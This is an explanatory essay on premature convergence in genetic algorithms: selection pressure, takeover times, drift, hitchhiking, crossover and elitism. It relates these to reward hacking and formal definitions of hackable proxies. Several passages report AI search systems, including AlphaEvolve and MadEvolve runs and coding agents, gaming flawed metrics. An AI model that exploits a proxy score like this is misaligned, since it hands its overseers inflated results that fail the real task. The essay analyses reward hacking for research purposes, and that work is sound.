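# Premature convergence in evolutionary search and its relation to reward hacking

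## What is a genetic algorithm, and what does it mean for it to exploit a proxy reward?

A genetic algorithm is a search method, loosely modelled on natural selection, that improves a population of candidate solutions rather than a single one. John Holland and his students developed the original version in the 1970s, and engineers now use later versions for scheduling, robot movement planning, finance and much else. The user only has to supply a way to represent candidates and a score that rates each one.

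Genetic algorithms often have two problems. The members of the population tend to become near-copies of one another, and when this happens before the search has found anything good, it is called premature convergence. The score is also often only a stand-in for what the user wants, so a candidate can score very well while doing the job badly, which is called reward hacking. Premature convergence might explain reward hacking, because selection concentrates the population on a small group of very high-scoring candidates, and mistakes in the scoring are likely to be found there. Judging this explanation requires care with the mechanics and even more with the definitions.

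### One generation

*A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) describes the canonical genetic algorithm, in which every candidate is a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s. A run starts with a population of random strings, say 100, and then repeats one loop.

The loop begins with an evaluation function, which assigns a number to each string. Whitley distinguishes this number from fitness, which in the canonical algorithm is the string's evaluation divided by the population's average. Unlike its evaluation, a string's fitness depends on the other strings, so a mediocre string reproduces often when the rest are worse.

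Fitness then determines which strings become parents. A string with fitness 1.36 is guaranteed one place in the pool of parents and has a 36% chance of a second. A string with fitness 0.54 has only a 54% chance of one place. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (Corne and Lones, 2018), a later overview, notes that practitioners generally prefer schemes that use only the order of the scores. For instance, in a tournament, the program draws a few strings at random, typically three or four, and the highest-scoring one becomes a parent. A string that scores 12 then beats one that scores 10 just as surely as it beats one that scores 1.

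Crossover makes new strings by pairing parents at random, cutting both members of each pair at the same random position and swapping the tails. For example, cutting 11111111 and 00000000 after the third position gives 11100000 and 00011111. Crossover can only recombine differences that remain in the population, so two identical parents produce copies of themselves wherever the cut falls.

Mutation adds variety by flipping each bit with a small probability. Whitley says this probability is usually less than 1%, while Corne and Lones give 4 to 8%. The mutation rate is the expected number of flips per new candidate, so a 20-bit string with a 5% chance of flipping each bit has a mutation rate of one.

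Finally, the new strings replace the old ones, completing a generation. The canonical algorithm replaces the whole population at once, while other versions, such as Whitley's Genitor, insert one child at a time and delete the worst string. The score is the only information about quality that the algorithm uses.

### Selection pressure, elitism and diversity

Selection pressure is how strongly the algorithm favours higher-scoring candidates as parents or survivors. In tournament selection, larger tournaments increase the pressure. If the program holds as many tournaments as there are strings, with two entrants each, the best string becomes a parent twice on average and a middle-ranked string once. With four entrants each, those averages become 4 and 0.5. Whitley mentions a much harsher case, in which the best 5 strings out of 100 do 95% of the reproducing, and notes that the effective population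 is then far smaller than 100. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) quantifies selection pressure by calculating takeover time, the number of generations that copies of the best candidate need to fill the population when selection acts alone.

The basic loop can lose a good string, which may not be selected as a parent or may be altered by crossover or mutation. Elitism prevents this by copying the best strings found so far into the next generation unchanged. Larry Eshelman's CHC, one of the algorithms in Whitley's tutorial, keeps the best distinct strings from the parents and offspring combined, so the population's top score can never fall. Because elitism chooses strings by score, it also preserves a string whose high score is a mistake.

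Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, distinguishes variety in the strings themselves from variety in the solutions they represent. If the score depends only on the number of 1s, then 1100 and 0011 are different strings but the same solution. A population can therefore contain many different strings while all its members do the same thing. Variety in what candidates do is called "behavioural diversity". Sudholt describes premature convergence as collapse onto copies, or near-copies, before the search has explored the space properly. A more precise test than "properly" is whether better-scoring candidates exist that crossover and mutation will rarely reach from the current population.

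Evolution strategies are closely related to genetic algorithms and usually work on lists of numbers. Corne and Lones explain that each mutation perturbs every number instead of changing a few positions. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) applies the modern form to language models. This form averages the perturbations, weighted by the reward each one received, and moves a single set of parameters in the direction of that average instead of breeding from the perturbed copies.

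### Proxy reward and true objective

Whitley warned that an evaluation may be only partial. A program that evolves a controller for a machine cannot test it in every state the machine might enter, so it tests a sample of them. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) distinguishes the objective, which is what the designer wants, from the objective function, which is what the algorithm maximises. In AI safety, these are called the true objective and the proxy reward, and the search has access only to the proxy reward. An exploit is a candidate with a high proxy reward and a low value on the true objective.

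Evolutionary computation has its own term for something very similar. When evaluation takes a lot of resources, engineers often train a model that needs fewer to approximate it. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021) calls a point a "false optimum" if it is best under the approximation but not under the original function. In a protein design example from *Janus* (2026), a search guided by such a model raised the predicted score to about 5.6 while the proteins' measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

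Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail or damage the true objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from across machine learning, sorts the cases into two kinds. Some learners satisfy a badly specified reward, and others break constraints that the designers assumed but never enforced. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system in which a language model writes the mutations to a program. For example, one user's run changed what "length" meant for a list.

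### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and its return is the total reward that it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. In symbols, write P(a) for the expected proxy return of policy a and T(a) for its expected true return. The proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains some a and b with

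P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b).

Their illustration uses bit strings. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and three bits record which rooms it cleans. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Small differences in value can also matter. A proxy that counts the rooms equally is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it scores the attic plus the bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

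How hard it is for a proxy to be unhackable depends on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't point in the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other, and any set of policies with volume contains two policies that differ by such a change. The condition is easier to meet on finite sets. For any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some proxy is unhackable even though it neither rates all the policies the same nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

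A genetic algorithm that uses bit strings of fixed length searches a finite set, so its proxy reward is not necessarily hackable. However, one population can have a higher average proxy reward but a lower average true value than another, even if the proxy never ranks a worse candidate above a better one. For example, three candidates could have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 0 and 1. A population made up entirely of the middle candidate averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, while a mix of 60% worst and 40% best averages 0.4 and 0.8.

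The definition suits evolutionary search because it covers more than optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum. But they also say that hackability by no means guarantees hacking, since the damaging pair of policies may be one that no search would find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy it produces will be good or bad.

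Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the condition too restrictive to be useful because only a rescaled copy of the true reward would meet it. This is roughly true for stochastic policies but not for finite sets of policies. They instead define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. This definition matches how people choose proxies in practice and sets a threshold for a bad outcome, but what counts as reward hacking then depends on the choice of base policy.

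### Two peaks

In an invented example, a population of 100 strings, each 20 bits long, searches a space with two peaks. The honest peak consists of every string whose first ten bits are all 1; the other ten bits can change without lowering fitness. The exploit peak is the single string of all 0s.

| Region | Number of strings | Proxy reward | True value | Effect of one random flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
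| Honest peak | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | stays on the peak half the time |
| Exploit peak | 1 | 12 | 0 | always falls off |
| Everything else | 1,047,551 | close to 0 | close to 0 | almost always stays off both peaks |

The proxy is badly wrong about one string in about a million. That string, the exploit, makes the proxy hackable because it scores higher than any honest string on the proxy but lower on the true objective. Moving to the exploit also counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the base is a population of honest and off-peak strings. Proxy and true values agree almost perfectly in that population, and replacing every string with the exploit lowers the average true value to 0.

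Scores don't rise gradually toward either peak, so the search can find each one only by chance. About one random string in a thousand is on the honest peak, and about one in a million is on the exploit. The example therefore starts with at least one string of each kind in the population. Which peak the population then settles on depends on the mutation rate as well as the scores. Mutation alone can move a string from the honest peak to the exploit only by flipping at least ten bits at once.

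Because the exploit has the highest score of any string, a population that settles on it has not converged prematurely in the strict sense, whereas one that settles on the honest peak has.

The example also builds in the narrowness of the exploit, so it cannot count as evidence that real exploits are narrow.

### Three claims in one

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the feared mechanism, in which a single hack with an inflated score dominates parent selection and its descendants spread through the population. The broader explanation of reward hacking as a result of premature convergence combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

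- **The population converges.** Corne and Lones say that evolutionary algorithms "eventually converge to fairly small areas", but how fast this happens, and whether it happens too early, depends on the settings.
- **The region is narrow**, in the sense that most small changes to a candidate leave it. A population bunched in a small area may still be sitting in one corner of a wide plateau. Exploits can be broad too. If a scorer rewards length and barely checks correctness, almost any padding will do.
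- **The proxy and the true objective part company there.** This is a fact about the score, and it holds or fails whether or not any population ever visits the region.

Evolution can converge prematurely even when the intended behavior would earn the best possible score. In the maze experiment in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, the score was the robot's distance to the goal, so a robot that reached the goal would have scored best. Evolution instead got stuck on controllers that drove the robot close to the goal but behind a wall.

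Reward hacking can also occur without a converging population. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) considers best-of-n selection, in which a program draws n outputs from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. No outputs are bred from earlier ones and nothing carries over between calls, but a larger n creates more opportunities for an output to be selected because the scorer overrated it. Wahi distinguishes between the outputs a method can reach, the outputs its search finds, and the errors in the score. The paper also includes a limiting case in which a proxy overrates every output by the same amount, so every score is wrong but selecting on the proxy does no harm.

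*MadEvolve* (2026), which used language models to evolve algorithms for cosmology, encountered both reward hacking and premature convergence and traced them to different causes. Poorly built metrics led to reward hacking, which a change to the evaluator almost eliminated. Weighting the search too heavily towards its current best programs caused premature convergence, and the remedy was to keep several separate lineages alive. This is one project's account of its own tuning, not a controlled comparison, so it does not rule out that convergence made the hacking worse.

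## How does selection fill a population with copies of a few candidates?

Selection only changes how many copies of each existing string the next generation holds, so analysts often study it with crossover and mutation switched off. Takeover time is the number of generations selection alone needs to fill the population with copies of the best string, starting from a single copy.

### Takeover under tournament selection

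Goldberg and Deb derive the takeover time for tournaments with s entrants by tracking the strings that are not the best. Let P be the best string's share of the population and Q = 1 − P the share of everything else. A tournament yields a parent of the inferior kind only if all s entrants are inferior, which has probability Q^s. The expected shares in the next generation are therefore

next Q = Q^s, and next P = 1 − (1 − P)^s.

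In a population of 100, the best string's share, P, starts at 1%. With tournaments of two, P rises to about 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 47%, 72% and 92%, and passes 99% in the ninth generation. It almost doubles each generation at first, then its growth slows because copies of the best string increasingly compete against each other. With tournaments of ten, P rises to about 10%, then 63%, then over 99.9%, so the best string takes over in three generations.

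A general formula follows from the same equation. After t generations, Q equals its starting value raised to the power s^t. Takeover is complete, by Goldberg and Deb's convention, when one inferior string is left among N, so

(1 − 1/N)^(s^t) = 1/N.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − 1/N) is close to −1/N, gives s^t ≈ N ln N. Taking logarithms again gives

t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s.

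For 100 strings, takeover takes 8.8 generations at tournament size s = 2 and 2.7 at s = 10. A bigger population delays takeover surprisingly little, since 10,000 strings need only 16.5 generations at s = 2. Increasing the tournament size from two to four halves the time at any population size.

These equations track expected shares, but chance can eliminate a single copy. In 100 tournaments of two, a lone best string has about a 13% chance of never being drawn and so disappearing. Rudolph (2000), in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, points out that takeover time means little if the best string can die out. In one scheme he analyses, a copy of the better of two random strings replaces a randomly chosen member, and the best string is lost in almost half of all runs, a risk that elitism removes.

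### When the size of a score matters

The canonical genetic algorithm uses proportional selection, in which a string's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average. If the population contains two kinds of string and one scores r times as much as the other, the ratio of higher-scoring to lower-scoring strings grows by a factor of r in each generation. For the higher-scoring kind to go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio must grow 9,801-fold, which takes ln 9,801 / ln r generations.

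In the two-peak example from the previous section, suppose that one string is the exploit, the other 99 are honest, and selection acts alone.

| Honest score | Exploit score | Takeover, proportional selection | Takeover, tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | about 50 generations | 9 generations |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 generation | 9 generations |
| 1,010 | 1,012 | about 4,600 generations | 9 generations |

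In the second row, a bug has given the exploit an absurdly high score. Proportional selection gives it 99.9 of the next 100 places on average. Tournament selection gives it about s copies, so two at s = 2 and nearly ten at s = 10, exactly as many as it would have received for a score of 10.1. The third row adds 1,000 points to both of the original scores. The better string still leads by the same number of points, but proportional selection now barely favors it.

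Using ranks limits the damage from one wildly inflated score only by delaying it. The population holds alternatives for a few generations, and then copies of the exploit fill it. When the exploit's margin is small, as in the first row, tournaments spread it faster.

Proportional selection also tends to weaken as a run goes on. Goldberg and Deb analyze a population whose scores are evenly spaced from nearly zero to the maximum. The best string scores twice the average, so it initially gets two copies on average, as in a tournament of two. But the weak strings soon vanish, the average rises, and the remaining strings score almost as well as the best one. Takeover therefore needs about N ln N − 1 generations in a population of N strings, or roughly 460 for 100 strings. Engineers often rescale the scores in response. For example, raising every score to the power c cuts the time by a factor of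 about c.

### Comparing the schemes

Ranking selection sorts the population and assigns each string an expected number of copies based on its position in the list. In the linear version at its strongest setting, the top string gets two copies on average and the bottom one gets none. Goldberg and Deb show that this gives the same expected result as tournaments of two, so the takeover time is the same. Truncation selection discards everything below a cutoff and picks parents at random from the survivors. If the top half survives, the best string's share doubles every generation until it fills the population. If only the top tenth survives, its share grows tenfold every generation.

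Takeover time measures how quickly the best candidate fills the population. *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* (Motoki, 2002) instead calculates the proportion of candidates that are not chosen as parents in one round of selection. The table gives Motoki's figures for large populations alongside takeover times for 100 strings. The entry for proportional selection uses evenly spaced scores, which make the first round the same as in linear ranking.

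| Scheme | Generations to takeover | Candidates left without a copy in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, evenly spaced scores | about 460 | 43% at first |
| Linear ranking, strongest setting | 9 | 43% |
| Tournaments of two | 9 | 43% |
| Truncation to the top half | 7 | 57% |
| Tournaments of ten | 3 | 73% |
| Truncation to the top tenth | 2 | 90% |

Much of this loss would occur even if selection ignored scores. If the program picks 100 parents at random from 100 strings, each string has a (1 − 1/100)^100 chance, or about 37%, of never being picked. Tournaments of two raise the loss to only 43%. Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele had earlier estimated it at 25% for tournaments of two, and Motoki attributes part of the difference to their assumption that each string receives exactly its expected number of copies. The loss figure counts individuals, so it rises when a string with an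 identical copy isn't picked, even though the population may have lost no variety.

Selection schemes that replace one string at a time can favor the best string more strongly than they appear to. Whitley's Genitor picks parents by rank and always deletes the worst member of the population. Goldberg and Deb calculate that when ranking favors the best string as strongly as possible, its copies multiply by about 7.4 in the time Genitor takes to produce N offspring, where N is the population size. Even if Genitor chose parents at random, the factor would be about 2.7, because it never deletes the best string. Goldberg and Deb suspect that this rapid growth is why Whitley ended up needing large populations, or several separate ones.

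However, variety can last through much of a fast takeover. Rudolph averages the share of inferior strings over the whole period before takeover. For tournaments in which the winner overwrites the loser, that average is one half for any tournament size. If the better of two random strings instead overwrites the worst member of the population, takeover comes sooner than with tournaments of two, but his formulas give an average of 77% for 100 strings because the best string spreads slowly at first and quickly later.

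Goldberg and Deb suggest using these numbers as a guide to how long a run can go before mutation becomes the main source of exploration. They can't be used to predict how long a full run will last, because crossover and mutation keep supplying new strings.

### Genetic drift

A population can become uniform even if every string has the same score. Suppose that 50 strings out of 100 have a 1 at some position, 50 have a 0, and the position has no effect on the score. Drawing 100 parents at random will give 50 copies of each variant on average, but the count will typically be off by about five. If the number of 1s comes out at 55, the next draw is centred on 55, and nothing pulls the count back to 50. It drifts until it reaches 0 or 100, and then only mutation can change it.

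*Structural Drift* (2010) uses a formula by the population geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta for the average time one variant takes to spread through a whole population by chance. For N copies split evenly between two variants, it gives 2N ln 2, or about 1.4N generations, which is 139 for a population of 100. A variant's chance of spreading to every string equals its starting share, so one that begins in 30% of the strings has a 30% chance.

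Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured drift by giving every string the same score and applying selection alone. They call the number of generations until all strings are identical the "noise takeover time". With 100 strings and roulette-wheel selection, in which every pick is an independent spin, one-bit strings became uniform after about 130 generations on average, close to the theoretical figure. Strings of 100 bits took about 205, because nearly all of them start out different and the whole population has to descend from a single one. Populations of 200 and 400 such strings took 394 and 818 generations. Crossover does not prevent this convergence. Asoh and Mühlenbein (1994), in *On the mean convergence time of evolutionary algorithms without selection and mutation*, found that when offspring take each position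 from either parent at random, the time is still almost proportional to population size and grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions.

Drift takes 139 generations and takeover by tournament takes nine, so drift matters mainly where score differences are tiny or absent. *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) gives a rule of thumb for proportional selection. If a variant raises the score by a fraction a in a population of N, chance largely decides whether it spreads or dies out when 2aN is well below 1. In the third row of the table of exploits above, the advantage is 2 points in 1,010, so 2aN is about 0.4 for a population of 100. Selection would need 4,600 generations to fill that population with the exploit. Drift would make the population uniform long before then, and the honest strings might well be the ones that remain. A uniform population is therefore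 weak evidence that its shared features raised its score.

Uneven sampling causes drift, and a designer can reduce it without changing the selection pressure. Stochastic universal sampling replaces the independent spins with one spin of a wheel that has N evenly spaced pointers, so each string gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. When all the scores are equal, every string gets exactly one copy and drift stops. Gulayeva and colleagues ran this scheme for 100,000 generations and never saw a population converge. When they used linear ranking on 300 strings, switching from independent spins to this method raised the average convergence time from about 450 generations to about 1,200.

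Their other measure, the pure reproduction rate, is the proportion of strings that become parents when scores play no role. It is 63% for independent spins, which leaves the 37% loss that Motoki gives, and 75% for tournaments of two if no string can enter a second tournament until every string has entered one. Larger populations usually slow drift, except under exponential ranking, where expected copies fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. There, the proportion of strings that reproduce shrinks as the population grows, so large populations converged sooner than small ones in experiments that used universal sampling and held that factor fixed.

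Rogers and Prügel-Bennett (1999), in *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes*, take a different approach and ask how quickly drift removes the variance in a population's scores. They prove that the expected variance shrinks each round by the factor

1 − V/(N − 1),

where V is the variance in the number of copies a string receives. For ordinary generational selection this comes to a loss of 1/N per generation. Copying one random string over another doubles the rate, and a simple model of Eshelman's CHC halves it. After 100 generations with 100 strings, about 37%, 13% and 61% of the original variance would remain in the three cases.

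A search that loses some variants by chance can still be faster than one that avoids such losses. *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (2024) studies a compact relative of the genetic algorithm that stores only the frequency of 1s at each position. Large updates let drift push some frequencies the wrong way, but correcting those mistakes later can be quicker than taking steps small enough to avoid them.

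If selection mistakenly eliminates a variant, only mutation can restore it. Leung, Gao and Xu (1997) prove in *Degree of population diversity* that without mutation, diversity goes to zero with probability one. They call this loss premature convergence, which is a looser use of the term because the theorem applies whether or not the lost variants were worth keeping. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the loss takes. A companion paper, *Characteristic analysis and prevention on premature convergence in genetic algorithms* (1997), reports that the tendency to converge is inversely proportional to population size. The amount of mutation needed to maintain diversity also depends on the strength of selection.

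### Hitchhiking

Selection acts on whole strings, so a feature can spread just because it was in a successful one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Harvey found a clear case in a 1987 experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which some features that looked useless did not die out.

Hinton and Nowlan's experiment used 1,000 strings, each with 20 positions. Each position was right, wrong, or a question mark, which the string guessed afresh on each of up to 1,000 trials. A string stopped when it got all 20 positions right on the same trial, and the earlier it stopped, the higher it scored, on a scale from 1 to 20. Since a single wrong position ruled out success, nearly every string in the first generations scored 1. Evolution soon eliminated the wrong positions, but many question marks remained. Hinton and Nowlan commented that selection does very little to replace the last few,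 since a few trials are almost always enough to guess them correctly. Richard Belew later argued that the question marks were still disappearing.

Harvey reran the experiment and marked the genetic material of the first winner, which typically appeared around generations 5 to 15 with a score nearly 20 times the other strings' scores. Because selection was proportional to score, at least half of the population's genetic material came from that one string within about ten generations. The string's mix of right answers and question marks had arisen by chance, and it spread with the string.

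After that, selection had only small differences in score to act on. A string with four question marks and 16 right answers scores 19.7 on average, against 20 for a perfect one. Drift then eliminated the right answer at some positions. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one position had a question mark in every string by generation 500.

The rule of thumb for drift would not have predicted all of this. When four question marks remain, the advantage of replacing one gives 2aN of about 15, which should be enough for selection to overcome drift. Harvey argues that the first winner's spread had already left almost the whole population with question marks at some positions before the weaker selection took effect. Compressing the scores to a range of 1 to 2 only delayed the sweep, typically to around generation 50, and it was still sharp.

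Hitchhiking can also prevent progress elsewhere in the string. The Royal Road functions, designed to demonstrate the benefits of crossover, award points for completed blocks of 1s. Once a string completes a block, copies of that string spread through the population, carrying the 0s in its other positions with them. These 0s displace half-finished blocks in other strings, especially blocks close to the completed one, since crossover seldom separates neighbours. Holland and Mitchell (1993) review experiments in which a simple hill climber, working on one string with random mutations, significantly outperformed a genetic algorithm on one of these functions. An idealised genetic algorithm was faster still, so combining blocks does not seem to be the problem.

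An exploit would spread unnecessary details in the same way. If three positions are enough to get a falsely high score, selection still copies the entire string, and soon the whole population has the same value at every position. Most of those values could change without breaking the exploit, but someone inspecting the population might conclude that it needs all of them and must sit on a very narrow peak. Testing whether it does requires changing the string and scoring it again.

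Harmful passengers can be hard to remove. Goldberg and Deb note that the wait for mutation to restore a lost combination grows exponentially with the number of positions involved. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping when a string is copied, one lost bit returns in about one copy in 100. If three bits are useful only together, and no string has any of them, all three appear in about one copy in a million.

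## Do crossover and elitism speed up convergence or hold it back?

Takeover times describe the effect of selection alone. Crossover cannot bring back a variant that the population has lost, but it can help mutation keep the top-scoring strings varied when many are tied. Elitism preserves a top-scoring individual even when only one copy exists, whether it is a good solution or an exploit.

### What crossover can reach

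Crossover can produce fewer distinct offspring as the population becomes more uniform. If a population of 20-bit strings still varies at every position, repeated crossover could in principle produce any of the 1,048,576 possible strings. Once ten positions have become uniform, it can produce at most 1,024 strings, and once 17 positions have, it can produce at most eight.

A single crossover can produce far fewer combinations. If two parents differ at ten positions, crossover with one cut can produce 18 new children. Uniform crossover, which takes each position from either parent with equal probability, can produce 1,022.

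In the two-peak example, every honest string begins with ten 1s, so crossover between two honest strings always produces another honest string and never the exploit, however varied the other ten bits are.

Crossover can also hinder the spread of an exploit that is already in the population. A uniform crossing of the exploit with an honest string nearly always produces a string between the peaks, where scores are close to 0, so in practice an exploit child needs two exploit parents. With tournaments of two, an exploit with share E of the population has share 1 − (1 − E)² among the parents. If every child comes from crossover, the exploit's share among the children is the square of its share among the parents. A lone exploit in 100 strings would make up 2% of the parents but only 0.04% of the children. On average, the exploit's share grows only if it is already above about 38%, and otherwise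 shrinks.

This obstruction weakens if some children are copies of one parent. With tournaments of two, the expected number of copies of a lone exploit grows as long as crossover makes fewer than half of the children. The obstruction also depends on how much of the string the exploit needs. An exploit that needed only three adjacent positions would pass intact to one of the two children at 17 of the 19 possible cut points.

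### Crossing a gap

Theorists often study crossover and diversity with a test function called Jump, which scores strings of n bits. The score rises with the number of 1s until only k zeros remain. Strings with fewer zeros score much lower, except for the string of all 1s, which has the highest score. With n = 10 and k = 3, a string with seven 1s scores 10, strings with eight and nine score 2 and 1, and the string of all 1s scores 13. A population easily reaches the strings with exactly k zeros, which all have the same score, and stalls there.

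To cross the gap without crossover, mutation must flip all k zeros in one copy and leave every other bit alone. At a mutation rate of one flip per string, this has probability

(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n − k).

The second factor is close to 1/e when k is small, so the wait is of order n^k. For n = 100 and k = 3, it is about 2.65 million copies.

Crossover shortens the wait if the parents have their zeros in different places. Two parents with no zeros in common differ at 2k positions, and uniform crossover picks the 1 at all of them with probability 4^(−k), which is 1 in 64 for k = 3. The table applies a formula from *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (Dang, Friedrich and colleagues, 2018) to pairs of parents with n = 100 and k = 3.

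| Positions at which the parents differ | Expected number of children until one is all 1s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,650,000 |
| 2 | 105,000 |
| 4 | 4,200 |
| 6 | 165 |

The benefit therefore depends on how different the parents are. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener, who introduced Jump, proved that crossover helps, but their proof needed crossover to be extremely rare. They relied on mutation to diversify the population and made pessimistic assumptions about how crossover would affect that diversity.

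Dang and colleagues show that crossover followed by mutation can instead produce a sudden burst of diversity. Their algorithm creates one child at a time and then deletes the lowest-scoring string, breaking ties at random. Suppose every string is 0001111111. Eventually mutation produces 0010111111, which has the same score. Crossing the two gives 0011111111 a quarter of the time. That string is in the gap and would be deleted if it were scored, but mutation changes it first. Turning any of its 1s into a 0 restores the score, and all but two of those changes create a third kind of string, such as 0011111011. With n = 100 and k = 3, about one child in 92 is a new string with the same score when the population is uniform, compared with about one in 11 when the two parents differ at two positions.

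From then on, the number of copies of the most common string follows a nearly fair random walk, so it regularly falls to half the population. For k of at least 3, Dang and colleagues prove that the expected time is at most of order n^(k − 1) log n when the population size is proportional to n. A slightly higher mutation rate removes the log n factor. In their experiments with k = 2 and k = 3, crossover cut the average time by a factor of up to 10,000. Mutation is still essential, because diversity declines quickly under crossover alone.

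Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm*, found that the walk is biased towards diversity. Once the most common string's share of the population has shrunk, both parents often come from the rest of the population, and their children seldom match the majority. After that share has fallen to half, it stays below three quarters for a time exponential in the population size, whereas the earlier proof gave a time only quadratic in it. This longer-lasting diversity lowers the expected time to order n^(k − 1), even for populations that grow only with the logarithm of n.

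However, the constant in the exponential is small. If every child comes from crossover, the proof bounds the chance of losing this diversity within t steps by roughly t² e^(−0.002N) for N strings. This bound is useless for 100 strings, and the population needs about 16,000 strings before the bound guarantees that diversity lasts a million steps with 99% probability. Diversity seems to last in much smaller populations. Doerr and colleagues plot one run with 20 strings and one with 200, each starting with all strings identical. In both runs, identical pairs soon became rare and stayed rare, and the typical distance between strings kept growing until the run found the optimum.

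If parents usually had no zeros in common, the wait on the plateau would be close to 4^k. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, prove a bound dominated by 4^k/p for part of the range of k, where p is the proportion of steps that use crossover. They also prove that this is the best possible order, unless p is so small that mutation alone would be quicker. Their result has several conditions:

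- Each crossing produces several competing children, and only the best of them can enter the population.
- The crossover rate p is at most of order 1/k.
- The population is at least of order kn.
- The gap k is small compared with the square root of n.

For a three-bit gap in a 500-bit string, the constants in the proof require roughly 70,000 strings, more than 300 children per crossing, and crossover in fewer than one step in 500. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Opris and colleagues conjecture that the ordinary algorithm, with one child per crossing, is just as fast.

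In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) still give n^(k − 1) as the main term in the best bound for the ordinary algorithm. They report a common belief that crossover reduces diversity or barely affects it, but they get crossover to increase diversity by changing how the algorithm picks parents. Their version often pairs the two strings that differ most. Mutation occasionally creates a pair further apart than any before it, and crossover then makes more pairs at that distance, so deleting one string no longer undoes the gain. The expected time falls to order k 4^k n log n. The proof does not cover picking parents at random or by score.

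In all these proofs, diversity builds up among strings that tie for the top score. Selection favors none of them over the others, so crossover and mutation only have to counteract drift. When an exploit outscores everything else, selection favors it over the tied strings, and the Jump results give no reason to expect diversity to survive.

### Keeping the best string

The 13% chance that one round of tournaments of two eliminates a lone best string among 100 is 0.99^200. The 100 tournaments have 200 places, and each place goes to another string with probability 0.99. The first round leaves one copy of the best string 27% of the time and two copies another 27%, and those copies can be eliminated the same way in the next round.

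Let q be the probability that the line descending from a single string eventually dies out. If the string leaves j copies, all of their lines die out with probability of about q^j. The number of copies is close to a Poisson variable with mean 2, so

q = e^(−2(1 − q)).

A lone best string has about a 20% chance of being lost permanently, even though selection favours it, and most of these losses happen in the first round. Tournaments of four lower the chance of losing it in the first round, and of ever losing it, to about 2%. Elitism makes both chances zero at any tournament size.

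By the same arithmetic, a search without elitism would lose one in five lone exploits to chance before they could spread, and mutation would remove more if the peak is narrow. Elitism keeps the exploit available as a parent in every later generation, as do coding agents that keep their best-scoring program.

How far a protected exploit spreads depends on how many strings elitism preserves. Suppose every child comes from uniform crossover, as in the earlier case, and the program carries over only the single best string. The exploit can't disappear, but a second copy appears in only about one generation in 25, and the exploit usually stays far below the 38% it needs. The run's best result could then be the exploit even though nearly all of the population was honest.

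An algorithm that always deletes the lowest-scoring string, as Whitley's Genitor does, never deletes a copy of the exploit while an honest string remains. The copies would therefore accumulate even if the algorithm chose parents at random and used uniform crossover for every child. With i copies among 100 strings, a child is an exploit with probability of about (i/100)². The waits for each new copy add up to about 16,000 children, or 160 generations' worth, before the exploit takes over.

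### Guarantees in the limit

Elitism also affects whether a genetic algorithm converges, in the sense that the probability of having the highest-scoring string in the population tends to 1. This is different from the population becoming uniform. *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) proves that the canonical algorithm never converges in this sense.

The proof treats each possible population as a state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Mutation can flip any combination of bits, so any population can turn into any other in one generation, though usually with a tiny probability. The probability of each population therefore settles at a fixed value above zero, whatever the starting population. This includes populations without the optimum, so the run finds and loses the optimum infinitely often.

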